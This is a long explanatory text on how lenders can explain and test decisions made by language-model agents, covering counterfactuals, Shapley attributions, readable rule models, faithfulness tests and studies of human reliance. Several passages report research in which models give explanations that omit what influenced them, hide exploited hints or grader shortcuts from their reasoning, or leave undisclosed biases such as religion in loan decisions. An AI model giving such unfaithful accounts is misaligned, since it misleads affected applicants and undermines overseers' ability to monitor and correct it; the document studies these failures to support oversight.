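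In the law school example, the final counterfactuals for Black students included changing their race to white, which showed that the model's prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students, from the same model, did not include race. Wachter and colleagues therefore caution that a counterfactual can show that a factor mattered, but a factor's absence is not evidence that it was irrelevant.

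Advice can also fail because of a factor it doesn't mention. Barocas and colleagues describe a loan applicant who would be approved with a higher income. The applicant finds a better-paid job and applies again, but the lender refuses again because the model also counts length of employment, which has just dropped to zero. The model may also have changed by then. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues argue that a lender should treat a counterfactual as a promise and grant the loan to anyone who makes the recommended change.

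The lender's choice among correct answers gives it some power over the applicant. The applicant could reach a payment of €130 by borrowing about half as much, or by borrowing the full amount for longer and paying more interest. A lender that suggests only the longer loan earns more without saying anything false.

Counterfactuals also assume that the recorded data is correct. Suppose the lender's policy requires a three-month average income, and the applicant's is €3,600 rather than the recorded €3,200. The 40% limit would then have allowed a payment of up to €290, so an applicant who followed the advice to ask for €130 would get less than half the loan they qualify for. Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals help people find errors in their data. They can if the explanation states the recorded figure, as in "your income of €3,200 would have had to be €3,500".

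### Explaining a run of many steps

Attributions and counterfactuals require the lender to know the input factors and to be able to recalculate the result with little computation after changing one. The lender can do this with a debt ratio or a credit score, but an agent decides during the run which information to collect. The Shapley calculation above attributes 7.66 points to income, taking the €3,200 as given. If the agent's decisive mistake was to request only August's income, the calculation cannot reveal it, because the choice of month is not one of the factors.

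Recalculating is also harder. If the lender changes the income that the tool returns, the agent may respond by requesting bank statements, and then more than one thing has changed. Runs also vary, so the lender might find that the agent approves a payment of €130 in seven runs out of ten, which is hard to turn into clear advice for the applicant.

*AgentSHAP* (2025) tries to adapt Shapley values to agents by treating the agent's tools as the players. It runs the agent with different subsets of its tools and measures how similar each response is to the one the agent gives with all of them. A tool gets a high score if removing it changes the response a lot. In the loan case, the income tool would probably score highly whether the agent requested one month or three, so the score wouldn't help find the mistake. Similarity is also a risky measure for decisions, because a refusal and an approval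 can differ by one word.

*SkillShapley* (2026) scores each step in an agent's written instructions by how much it contributes across a set of benchmark tasks. Every altered set of instructions requires running the agent again, so testing all combinations of ten steps would take 1,024 runs, or 5,120 if each combination were run five times. The paper's estimator is designed to limit the number of runs. The scores are useful to a developer but do not explain a particular refusal.

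#### Attributions and traces compared

In February 2026, Chaduvula and colleagues compared feature attribution with diagnosis from traces. They first applied SHAP and LIME to ordinary models that sorted job advertisements into IT and non-IT. To test stability, they slightly changed the data and checked whether the factors kept the same order of importance. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, the rankings for a simple word-based model scored 0.86 and those for a neural network scored 0.61.

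They then collected traces from agents on two benchmarks. TAU-bench Airline consists of customer service tasks such as rebooking a flight, and AssistantBench of research tasks on the web. Without seeing whether a run had succeeded, GPT-5 read its trace and flagged violations in six categories. These are the results for the 50 airline tasks:

| Violation | Flagged in failed runs | Flagged in successful runs |
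|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the current state | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Actions that don't fit the user's goal | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Departing from the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Failing to notice or recover from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Calling a tool incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% |

Losing track of the state, for example by acting on an outdated booking, was the clearest sign of failure. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of the runs flagged for this and 73.5% of the others. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents often recover from them. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 flagged a wrong choice of tool in nearly half of the failed runs and in none of the successful ones, but only two of the 33 runs succeeded.

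Chaduvula and colleagues brought attribution into the comparison by training a small model to predict success from the six flags and applying SHAP to it. SHAP ranked fit with the user's goal first, followed by state tracking and correct tool calls. They conclude that attribution can summarise what tends to go wrong across many runs but cannot reliably show where a particular run failed.

That conclusion is probably right, but this test adds little support for it. SHAP explained the small model rather than the agent, and it received only six yes-or-no flags, which left out the order of events, so no method could have found the faulty step from them. The paper also reports no check of GPT-5's flags against human labels, and the percentages in its table imply 19 failed runs, although it gives the number as 22 elsewhere.

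They do not rule out attribution for a single step if it comes with the options the agent had and the information it was working from. A reviewer of the loan agent could use the trace to find the step that matters and then test what influenced it.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can read instead of trying to explain complex ones. A separate explanation can't match a complex model in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the complex model. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing.

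Rudin calls it a myth that complex models are more accurate than simple ones, at least for structured data with meaningful factors. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a computer-generated list of three rules performed about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error.

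However, Rudin says that COMPAS is not a machine learning model and that people could probably read it if the company published it. The example is therefore better evidence against secret models than against complex ones. Her other evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. Because the researchers could understand the results, they found errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than a different algorithm would have.

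Finding a short and accurate set of rules takes work. One approach is to search for the model with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, each extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. If three rules misclassify 8% of past loans and ten misclassify 6%, the totals are 0.08 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.11 and 0.06 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.16, so the lender would choose the three rules.

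Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could ban complex or secret models wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, puts the burden of proof on the deployer and predicts that complex or secret models would then rarely, if ever, make these decisions. A milder proposal would only require companies to report how accurate a readable alternative is. A lender could do this voluntarily by testing both models on past applications.

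#### Objections

Lundberg and Lee had taken the opposite view on accuracy a year earlier, writing that complex models often perform best on large modern datasets. The two positions are partly compatible, because Rudin's claim is strongest for data that fits in a table, and she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Most of a loan application fits in a table, but language models are much better than a list of rules at reading the parts that don't, such as payslips in many formats and a letter about an illness.

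Wachter and colleagues worried that legally requiring companies to explain a model's logic to laypeople could rule out many standard methods. They offered counterfactuals as a way to help people without such a requirement. Rudin doubts that counterfactuals are enough, partly because the smallest change differs from person to person, and the problems with the €130 answer support her view.

Companies may also fear that people will manipulate a model if they can read it. Rudin replies that in a well-designed system, the only way to get a better score is to become a better borrower. This is true for an applicant who pays off debts to get below 40%, but not for one who hides a debt. She admits that readable models are harder to build and that many organisations lack the staff to build them.

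A readable model can also be unfair. Wachter and colleagues cite a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which restricting a model mainly to factors that people considered fair made its predictions slightly more racist and less accurate. People can read a rule and still misjudge its effects, so a lender should also compare the rule's results across groups.

### Letting the agent collect facts and a rule decide

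A lender can use a language model to read documents and still have a readable decision if it separates the two jobs. In the loan case, this could work as follows:

1. The agent fills in a form with the applicant's income for each of the last three months, the existing payments and the requested payment. For each figure, it records the document and line where it found it.
2. An ordinary program checks the form. If a month is missing or two documents disagree, it sends the case to a caseworker.
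3. The program averages the three incomes, adds the payments, calculates the ratio and compares it with 40%.
4. The program inserts the result and the figures into a standard letter.

Suppose the applicant earned €3,900 in June, €3,700 in July and €3,200 in August. An agent that requested only August would leave two fields empty, and the program would stop. With all three months, the average is €3,600 and the applicant gets the loan.

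If the program refuses someone, the lender knows why. Lundberg and Lee, whose method is meant for complex models, write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The lender can also calculate counterfactuals exactly and be sure that a higher income never hurts the applicant.

For this to work, the agent must have no other way to refuse an application. If it can send letters itself, or mark an application as incomplete and let it expire, it can still reject people for reasons that aren't in the rule. The lender should let only the program issue refusals and should regularly check which applications never reach the program.

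A fixed rule also has drawbacks. It treats everyone at 41% alike, including an applicant with large savings. A lender can allow for such cases by having the agent flag them for a caseworker, who may approve the loan despite the rule and writes down why. When a decision depends mostly on judgement, such as whether to postpone payments because of illness, there may be no acceptable rule, and the lender would do better to have a person decide.

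The agent's judgement can also affect which facts it enters in the form. Suppose €400 of the July income was a bonus, and the agent leaves it out because it considers bonuses irregular. The average falls to €3,467, the ratio rises to 40.4%, and the program refuses the loan. The letter would describe the calculation correctly, but the applicant would have lost the loan because of the agent's choice. The lender can prevent this by adding a rule about bonuses. It should also print all three monthly incomes in the letter, so the applicant can see that July is €400 short.

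## Testing whether an explanation is true of the decision

If the lender lets a language model decide and write its own reasons instead of applying a fixed rule, somebody has to test those reasons. Nobody can compare them with the model's actual reasoning, so researchers compare them with the model's behaviour. They change one input, run the model again, and check whether the decision changes and whether the reasons mention that input.

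In the loan case, a reviewer could change only the applicant's postcode and rerun the agent. If the agent now approves the loan, the postcode probably influenced the refusal, and a letter that mentions only the debt ratio left out something that mattered. An explanation can also fail by giving weight to an input that makes no difference.

### Scoring influence and mention

Suppose a reviewer runs this test 100 times, with different inputs and applications, and counts the results:

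| | Explanation mentions the input | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changes | 15 | 5 |
| Decision stays the same | 20 | 60 |

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a score called Phi-CCT, which is the correlation between influence and mention. If a and b are the counts in the top row and c and d those in the bottom row, then

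Phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

= (15 × 60 − 5 × 20) / √(20 × 80 × 35 × 65) = 800 / 1,908 ≈ 0.42

A score of 1 means the explanations mention all the influential inputs and no others, and a score of 0 means mentions are unrelated to influence. Some tests use only the top row, where this agent gets 15 out of 20. An agent that listed every input in every letter would get a perfect score on such a test but no credit on Phi-CCT.

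Agents that omit very different numbers of influences can get nearly the same score. An agent that admitted only 4 of the 20 influential changes, and never mentioned a harmless one, would score 0.41, even though its letters would omit 16 influences instead of 5. The score also depends on the share of changes that are influential. An agent that mentions 75% of influential inputs and 25% of the others scores 0.42 here, but it would score 0.50 if half of the changes had been influential. A reviewer should therefore report all four counts.

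Phi-CCT also gives credit for mentioning an input when the explanation gets its effect backwards, as when a letter claims that a higher income counted against the applicant. It covers only the inputs that somebody thought to change.

### Planted hints and edited reasoning

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted a bias in the prompt, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the bias systematically shifted the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the reasoning text never mentioned it. This showed that reasoning text can be unfaithful, but not how often it is in ordinary use, because the researchers had built the prompts to mislead.

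In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning text without changing the question. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 reasoning texts for each question.

| Edit to the reasoning text | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it off partway | Whether the model had already settled on an answer | The full text changed the answer in under 10% of cases on three sets of school science questions, but in over 60% on algebra problems |
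| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | Whether the answer follows from the text | Much the same ranking of question sets |
| Replace it with dots | Whether extra computation alone improves the answer | No gain in accuracy |
| Reword it | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information | Almost no change in accuracy |

The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right without writing any reasoning, so reasoning could raise its accuracy only slightly. On the algebra problems, reasoning raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%. On seven of the eight sets, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one did. A capable model doing an easy task may therefore write reasoning that doesn't affect its answer, and dividing €1,400 by €3,200 is easy for any current model.

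These edits show whether the decision depends on the text, while the postcode test shows whether the text discloses what the decision depends on. A text can fail one test and pass the other. A person who decides in an instant can still describe the decision accurately afterwards, and Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the decision may be faithful. They had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning, so they could rule out some kinds of failure but could not confirm that a text was true.

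In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues also used planted hints, this time to test reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning text before answering. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Young reports that the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful texts tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length does not indicate honesty. When training rewarded the models for exploiting such hints, their reasoning text disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

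### What newer models admit

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters are public, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five text hints, not counting the sixth, which only reordered the options.

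Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning text as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference, and two models with 32 billion parameters were almost 25 percentage points apart.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in the earlier one, so higher scores here may not mean that models have become more candid since 2025. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge also changes the results considerably. A second method first searched the text for telltale phrases, such as a reference to the professor in the hint, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

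| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

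In the row about the professor, for example, the phrase search accepted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A text that mentions the professor but then claims to reach the same answer independently passes the phrase search but fails Claude Sonnet 4's test. Anyone who quotes a faithfulness rate should therefore include the definition of "mention" used to measure it.

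#### Reasoning text and final answer

Models often mention a hint in their reasoning text but not in their answer. With a rougher keyword search, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 influenced cases in the same way. Only the reasoning text mentioned the hint in 55.4% of them, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%.

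Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. That may read too much into the figures, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, which left no room for an acknowledgement. Whatever the cause, the loan applicant receives the answer, and the reasoning text stays in the trace. A reviewer who has the trace can compare the two before running any experiment. If the reasoning text discusses the postcode and the letter doesn't, the reviewer already has reason to doubt the letter.

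This comparison may not stay so useful. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that monitoring reasoning text had become less dependable for its newest model.

### A sentence about religion in a loan application

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loan decisions, which are closer to a lender's work than exam questions with planted hints. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, and compared the decisions. The loan test used 2,500 invented applications.

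One of the added details was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, with the same finances. In one pair of applications that received opposite decisions, the model treated the same debt ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Across all the pairs with differing decisions, the model cited religion in 12.4% of its responses.

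The agent in the invented refusal could likewise have decided on other grounds how much the debt ratio matters.

To reduce the risk of missing factors that nobody thinks to test, the researchers also gave a language model about 30 applications, without the decisions, and had it propose details that might matter. The search found effects of gender and race, which earlier studies had found by hand, as well as effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing. It can still miss factors that the model doesn't propose.

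Each version of an application received a single decision, so any one pair could differ by chance. The evidence for an effect is that more pairs favour one version than the other. This shows that the model tends to favour that version over many applications, but it cannot prove that religion determined the decision on any particular application.

### Explanations that help predict a model

The evidence so far mostly concerns what explanations leave out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests with planted hints are also becoming less useful, because capable models fall for the hints less and less often. They propose measuring what an explanation reveals instead. If a self-explanation describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

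Their test has four steps:

1. The model under test answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar case. It predicts the first model's answer to the similar case.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction again with the explanation in front of it.
4. The first model answers the similar case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

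They call the result normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them. The gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 0.30. An NSG of 1 would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative NSG would mean that they made the predictor less accurate overall.

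Mayne and colleagues used five predictors to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, staff turnover, marketing and moral dilemmas. The similar cases came from real datasets in most of these fields and differed from the original in at most two features. Self-explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%, so in the best cases they corrected about a third of the predictor's mistakes. The result held when the researchers changed the predictors or the prompts, and when they used reasoning text instead of the explanation written for the user.

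#### How much comes from self-knowledge

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whether or not it came from the model under test. To check this, the researchers swapped each self-explanation for one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five model families:

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
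|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that an outsider lacks. The difference is small but consistent, so they are probably right. But an outsider's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, which suggests that most of the gain comes from a reasonable account of how a model of this kind would decide, and little from self-knowledge.

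The averages also hide cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. These made up 5% to 15% of the total, depending on the model. In one, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that it followed a principle of not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so the men died both times. Its stated principle would have required going straight on again.

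Some failures are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. The researchers estimate that even a perfect predictor would have reached an NSG of only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B. The model's explanations achieved 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% must have other causes.

#### Prediction and cause

An explanation can predict decisions well and still give the wrong cause. Suppose most applicants from one district have high debt ratios, and the lender's agent refuses everyone who lives there. Letters that cite the debt ratio would help an observer predict most of these refusals. The observer would be wrong only about the district's applicants with low debt ratios, and a test that included few of them would barely reveal the error. Tests on real data are realistic, but income, occupation and address tend to vary together in that data. To separate their effects, a tester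 has to change one and hold the others fixed.

The prediction test is still very useful to a lender that wants to know whether explanations are generally informative, but it is less useful to a single applicant. Mayne and colleagues describe NSG as an average that may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. NSG was much lower on moral dilemmas (6.0%) than on diabetes (42.8%).

Hong and Roth (2026) report in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that explanations help people too. People and models predicted how another model would answer variations of a yes-or-no question, and both did better with explanations. The weaker predictor model gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger one about 15, partly because the stronger one predicted better without explanations. Explanations written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning.

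The gain depended on how the researchers varied the question, for instance by swapping a word for a synonym or changing "all" to "some". In the human part of the study, participants predicted first without the explanation and then with it, so thinking twice may have contributed to the improvement.

### Are these tests fair to self-explanations?

*From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper, argues that tests that change the input are poorly suited to language models. A model can give different answers to the same input, so a changed decision may be due to chance. Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, sometimes change a prediction too. If a tester removes the evidence that an explanation cites, the model may still give the same answer by relying on what it learned in training. Artificial inputs may also contain patterns that a model can exploit.

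These are good reasons to run the tests more carefully. A reviewer can repeat every run to account for chance and make harmless edits as a control. If deleting a comma changes the decision as often as changing the postcode does, the postcode has no special influence, though the lender would have a serious problem with decisions that depend on punctuation. The paper itself accepts that one can read it as a sign of an unfaithful explanation when removing evidence makes no difference.

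It mainly proposes judging self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. It recommends treating them as arguments for a person to evaluate. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

That would work well for a supervisor who reviews a draft refusal. The supervisor can check the figure and decide whether a debt ratio of 43.75% is a good reason to refuse the loan, regardless of how the agent came up with that reason. It doesn't work for the applicant once the agent has made the decision, because the applicant wants to know what happened, and the Dutch data protection authority rejects self-explanations for that purpose. The paper does not dispute this. It argues that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that an explanation has to be useful as well as faithful.

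### Training models to give true reasons

If models describe their decisions poorly, developers could train them to do it better. But there is no fixed set of correct explanations to train on, because the correct explanation depends on how the particular model decides, which may change during training.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) built an approximate answer key by hiding one word at a time (leave-one-out) to find the word that most influenced the model's answer. They then trained two small, older models to name that word, black it out, or replace it so that the answer would flip. An explanation passed if making the edit changed the answer.

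When the larger model judged the mood of social media posts, its pass rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming the word and from 30.3% to 59.5% for replacing it. Most other combinations also improved, though a few got worse. A low pass rate doesn't necessarily mean the explanation was false. Even when the researchers blacked out the words in their own key, the answer changed only about a third of the time, because a text often contains several words that support the same answer.

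The improvement carried over to other tasks mainly when the model had learned to name words. In that case, training on the mood of posts raised the pass rate by 7.2 percentage points on a logic task and 4.4 points on sorting news by topic. Models trained to black out or replace words did poorly on new tasks. But training in one style of explanation often helped with the others, which suggests that the models learned more than a fixed format.

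Cheah and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models directly on whether their explanations mentioned what had influenced their decisions. The researchers inserted either a random word or a user's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". A model earned a reward if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its decision, or left out one that hadn't.

For random words, this raised Phi-CCT to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 and 0.404 for Qwen3. Training the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision also worked, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552, but these models still failed to mention the influence when they explained a decision. For user opinions, the paper gives the same pair of scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for detecting the influence and for disclosing it. This may be a reporting mistake, so the results for random words are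 safer to rely on.

The gains from rewarding disclosure carried over to new sets of questions but barely to new kinds of insertion. After training on random words, Llama 3.1 scored 0.178 on user opinions. Training on opinions didn't help with random words, and Qwen3 showed no transfer in either direction. The researchers identified the influential insertions before training and never updated the list. Training may have changed the models' decisions, and some of the measured gain may come from that change.

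For a lender, the most important result is that disclosure training transfers weakly to new kinds of influence. A model trained to disclose the effect of a postcode might still omit the effect of a foreign name. The most harmful hidden factor is likely to be one that nobody included in the training.

### A test protocol for the refused loan

The following procedure suits a lender whose agent makes the decision and writes the letter. Its numbers are reasonable starting points, not an established standard.

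The reviewer should write down what the explanation predicts before testing it, because almost any result can look compatible with a letter afterwards. The letter attributes the refusal to a debt ratio above 40%. If that is true, the application should be approved when the ratio falls below the limit and nothing else stands in the way, and it should still be refused when only something unrelated changes.

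The reviewer holds everything else fixed by using the model version, instructions and settings from the trace and giving the agent the recorded tool results, except the one being tested.

**Choose four kinds of change.**

| Change | Example | What the letter predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A stated factor, enough to pass | Income of €3,600 (ratio 38.9%) or existing payments of €1,000 (39.1%) | Approval |
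| A stated factor, not enough to pass | Income of €3,300 (42.4%) | Refusal |
| A factor the letter doesn't mention | Postcode, first name, nationality, a sentence about religion | Refusal |
| A harmless edit | A missing comma, documents in another order | Refusal |

The reviewer should also test the unmentioned factors at an income of €3,450, where the ratio is 40.6%, because a hidden preference that is too weak to reverse a clear refusal may still reverse a close one. A language model can suggest further factors, as in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues.

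**A reviewer should run each version 20 times, including the unchanged application.** Suppose the agent refuses the unchanged application in all 20 runs but approves it in 5 of 20 with a new postcode. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Fisher's exact test, which compares two such counts, gives a 4.7% probability of a difference at least this large if the postcode had no effect. A reviewer who tests ten factors has ten chances of a false alarm and should divide the usual 5% threshold by ten, to 0.5%. Meeting that threshold would take 8 approvals in 20, for which the probability is 0.3%.

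A person should read the letter and the reasoning text in every case where the decision changed, and record whether the factor appears as a reason, only as a detail repeated from the application, or in a denial that it mattered. Arcuschin and colleagues count a denial as a mention. For a lender, a denial is worse than not mentioning the factor, because the letter would then contain a false statement.

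**Reject the explanation if one of these things happens:**

- The agent still refuses in most runs when the ratio is below 40%. The ratio then did not decide the case alone, and if the new letters give another reason, the original letter should have included it.
- An unmentioned factor changes the decision more often than chance and the harmless edits can account for, and the letters continue to cite only the debt ratio.
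- The unchanged application gets approvals in a substantial share of runs. No list of reasons can then fully explain why this applicant was unlucky, and the lender has a problem with the decision itself.

Arcuschin and colleagues treat a factor as hidden if the model cites it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed. That threshold is sensible for research on a model's general habits, but too lenient for decision letters. A model that cites a decisive factor 40% of the time would pass, yet more than half of the people affected would get a false explanation.

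**Test the agent on many applications before using it.** Twenty runs of one application can miss a preference that affects a few people in a hundred. For that, the lender needs pairs of applications that differ in one factor, and McNemar's test, which looks only at pairs with different decisions and checks whether they lean one way. The number of pairs needed is approximately

n = (z₁√p + z₂√(p − d²))² / d²

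Here p is the share of pairs with different decisions, and d is the difference in approval rates. The value of z₁ depends on the threshold for a false alarm, and z₂ on how sure the lender wants to be of finding a real effect. Suppose a foreign name changes the decision against the applicant in 7.5% of pairs and in the applicant's favour in 2.5%, so that p is 0.10 and d is 0.05. With ten factors to test (z₁ = 2.81) and an 80% chance of finding the effect (z₂ = 0.84), the lender needs about 530 pairs for each factor, or 10,600 decisions in total. Arcuschin and colleagues saved about a third of their runs by starting with a small sample and dropping factors that had little chance of mattering.

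The lender has to repeat these tests when it changes the model or the instructions, since the results apply only to the version it tested. If an explanation fails them, the lender should give the application to a caseworker, who can decide it afresh and write down the reasons. There is no point in asking the agent for a better explanation, because the new one would need the same tests.

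## How explanations, citations and traces change people's trust

A supervisor who approves refusals before they go out reads the draft letter, looks up the cited clause if they have time, and perhaps opens part of the trace. They can't rerun each application 20 times. What they read can persuade them to approve a refusal even when it is wrong.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how far they trust an answer. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an output or acting on it. A supervisor may say in a survey that they distrust the agent and still approve every refusal because the queue is long.

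People rely on an agent well when they accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. A lender that counts only how often supervisors agree with the agent can't tell whether an explanation helps them.

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| What the reviewer does | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Correct verdicts |
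|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews bare outputs | 48 (60%) | 4 (20%) | 64 |
| Reviews outputs with a persuasive explanation | 64 (80%) | 8 (40%) | 76 |
| Reviews outputs with an explanation that exposes errors | 64 (80%) | 2 (10%) | 82 |
| Accepts everything unread | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance by 20 percentage points for right and wrong outputs alike, so the reviewer is no better at telling them apart. A survey would probably show more trust. Correct verdicts also rise, from 64 to 76, because most outputs are right and the reviewer accepts more of them. But the reviewer also accepts twice as many wrong outputs, and would have reached more correct verdicts by accepting everything unread.

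The persuasive explanation prevents 16 needless rejections but adds 4 missed errors, so it does more harm than good if a missed error is more than four times as bad as a needless rejection. That seems likely in lending, where a needless rejection takes up some of a caseworker's time but a missed error may lose an applicant the loan.

### Explanations and wrong answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* whether explanations help a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. In the earlier experiments they reviewed, explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI would have done better still by itself. In one test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%.

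They therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Each condition had around 100 participants. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short argument for the test questions.

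On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting that answer. People working with the AI did better than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations to the confidence score never improved accuracy significantly.

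On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining only the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, these explanations helped a little when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes there.

People's opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to whether it improved their decisions. On the beer reviews, 53% found a human expert's explanations useful, compared with 38% for the AI's explanations, but the expert's explanations did not make decisions significantly more accurate. A lender that asks its supervisors which display they prefer may learn little about which one helps them catch mistakes.

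The AI in these tests was a classifier, not an agent, and participants found out after each answer whether they had been right. Some used this feedback to learn when to ignore the AI. By contrast, a supervisor at a lender may learn that a loan refusal was wrong only months later, if at all.

#### When a language model writes the answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from an invented language-model assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

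| What Theta showed | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Confidence in own answer when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so participants found many of the wrong answers more believable than the right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is the effect a reviewer needs.

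People felt more confident in their own answers with any of the three additions. With sources alone, they also relied less on Theta's wrong answers. A lender that measured only its supervisors' confidence would have rated all three additions a success.

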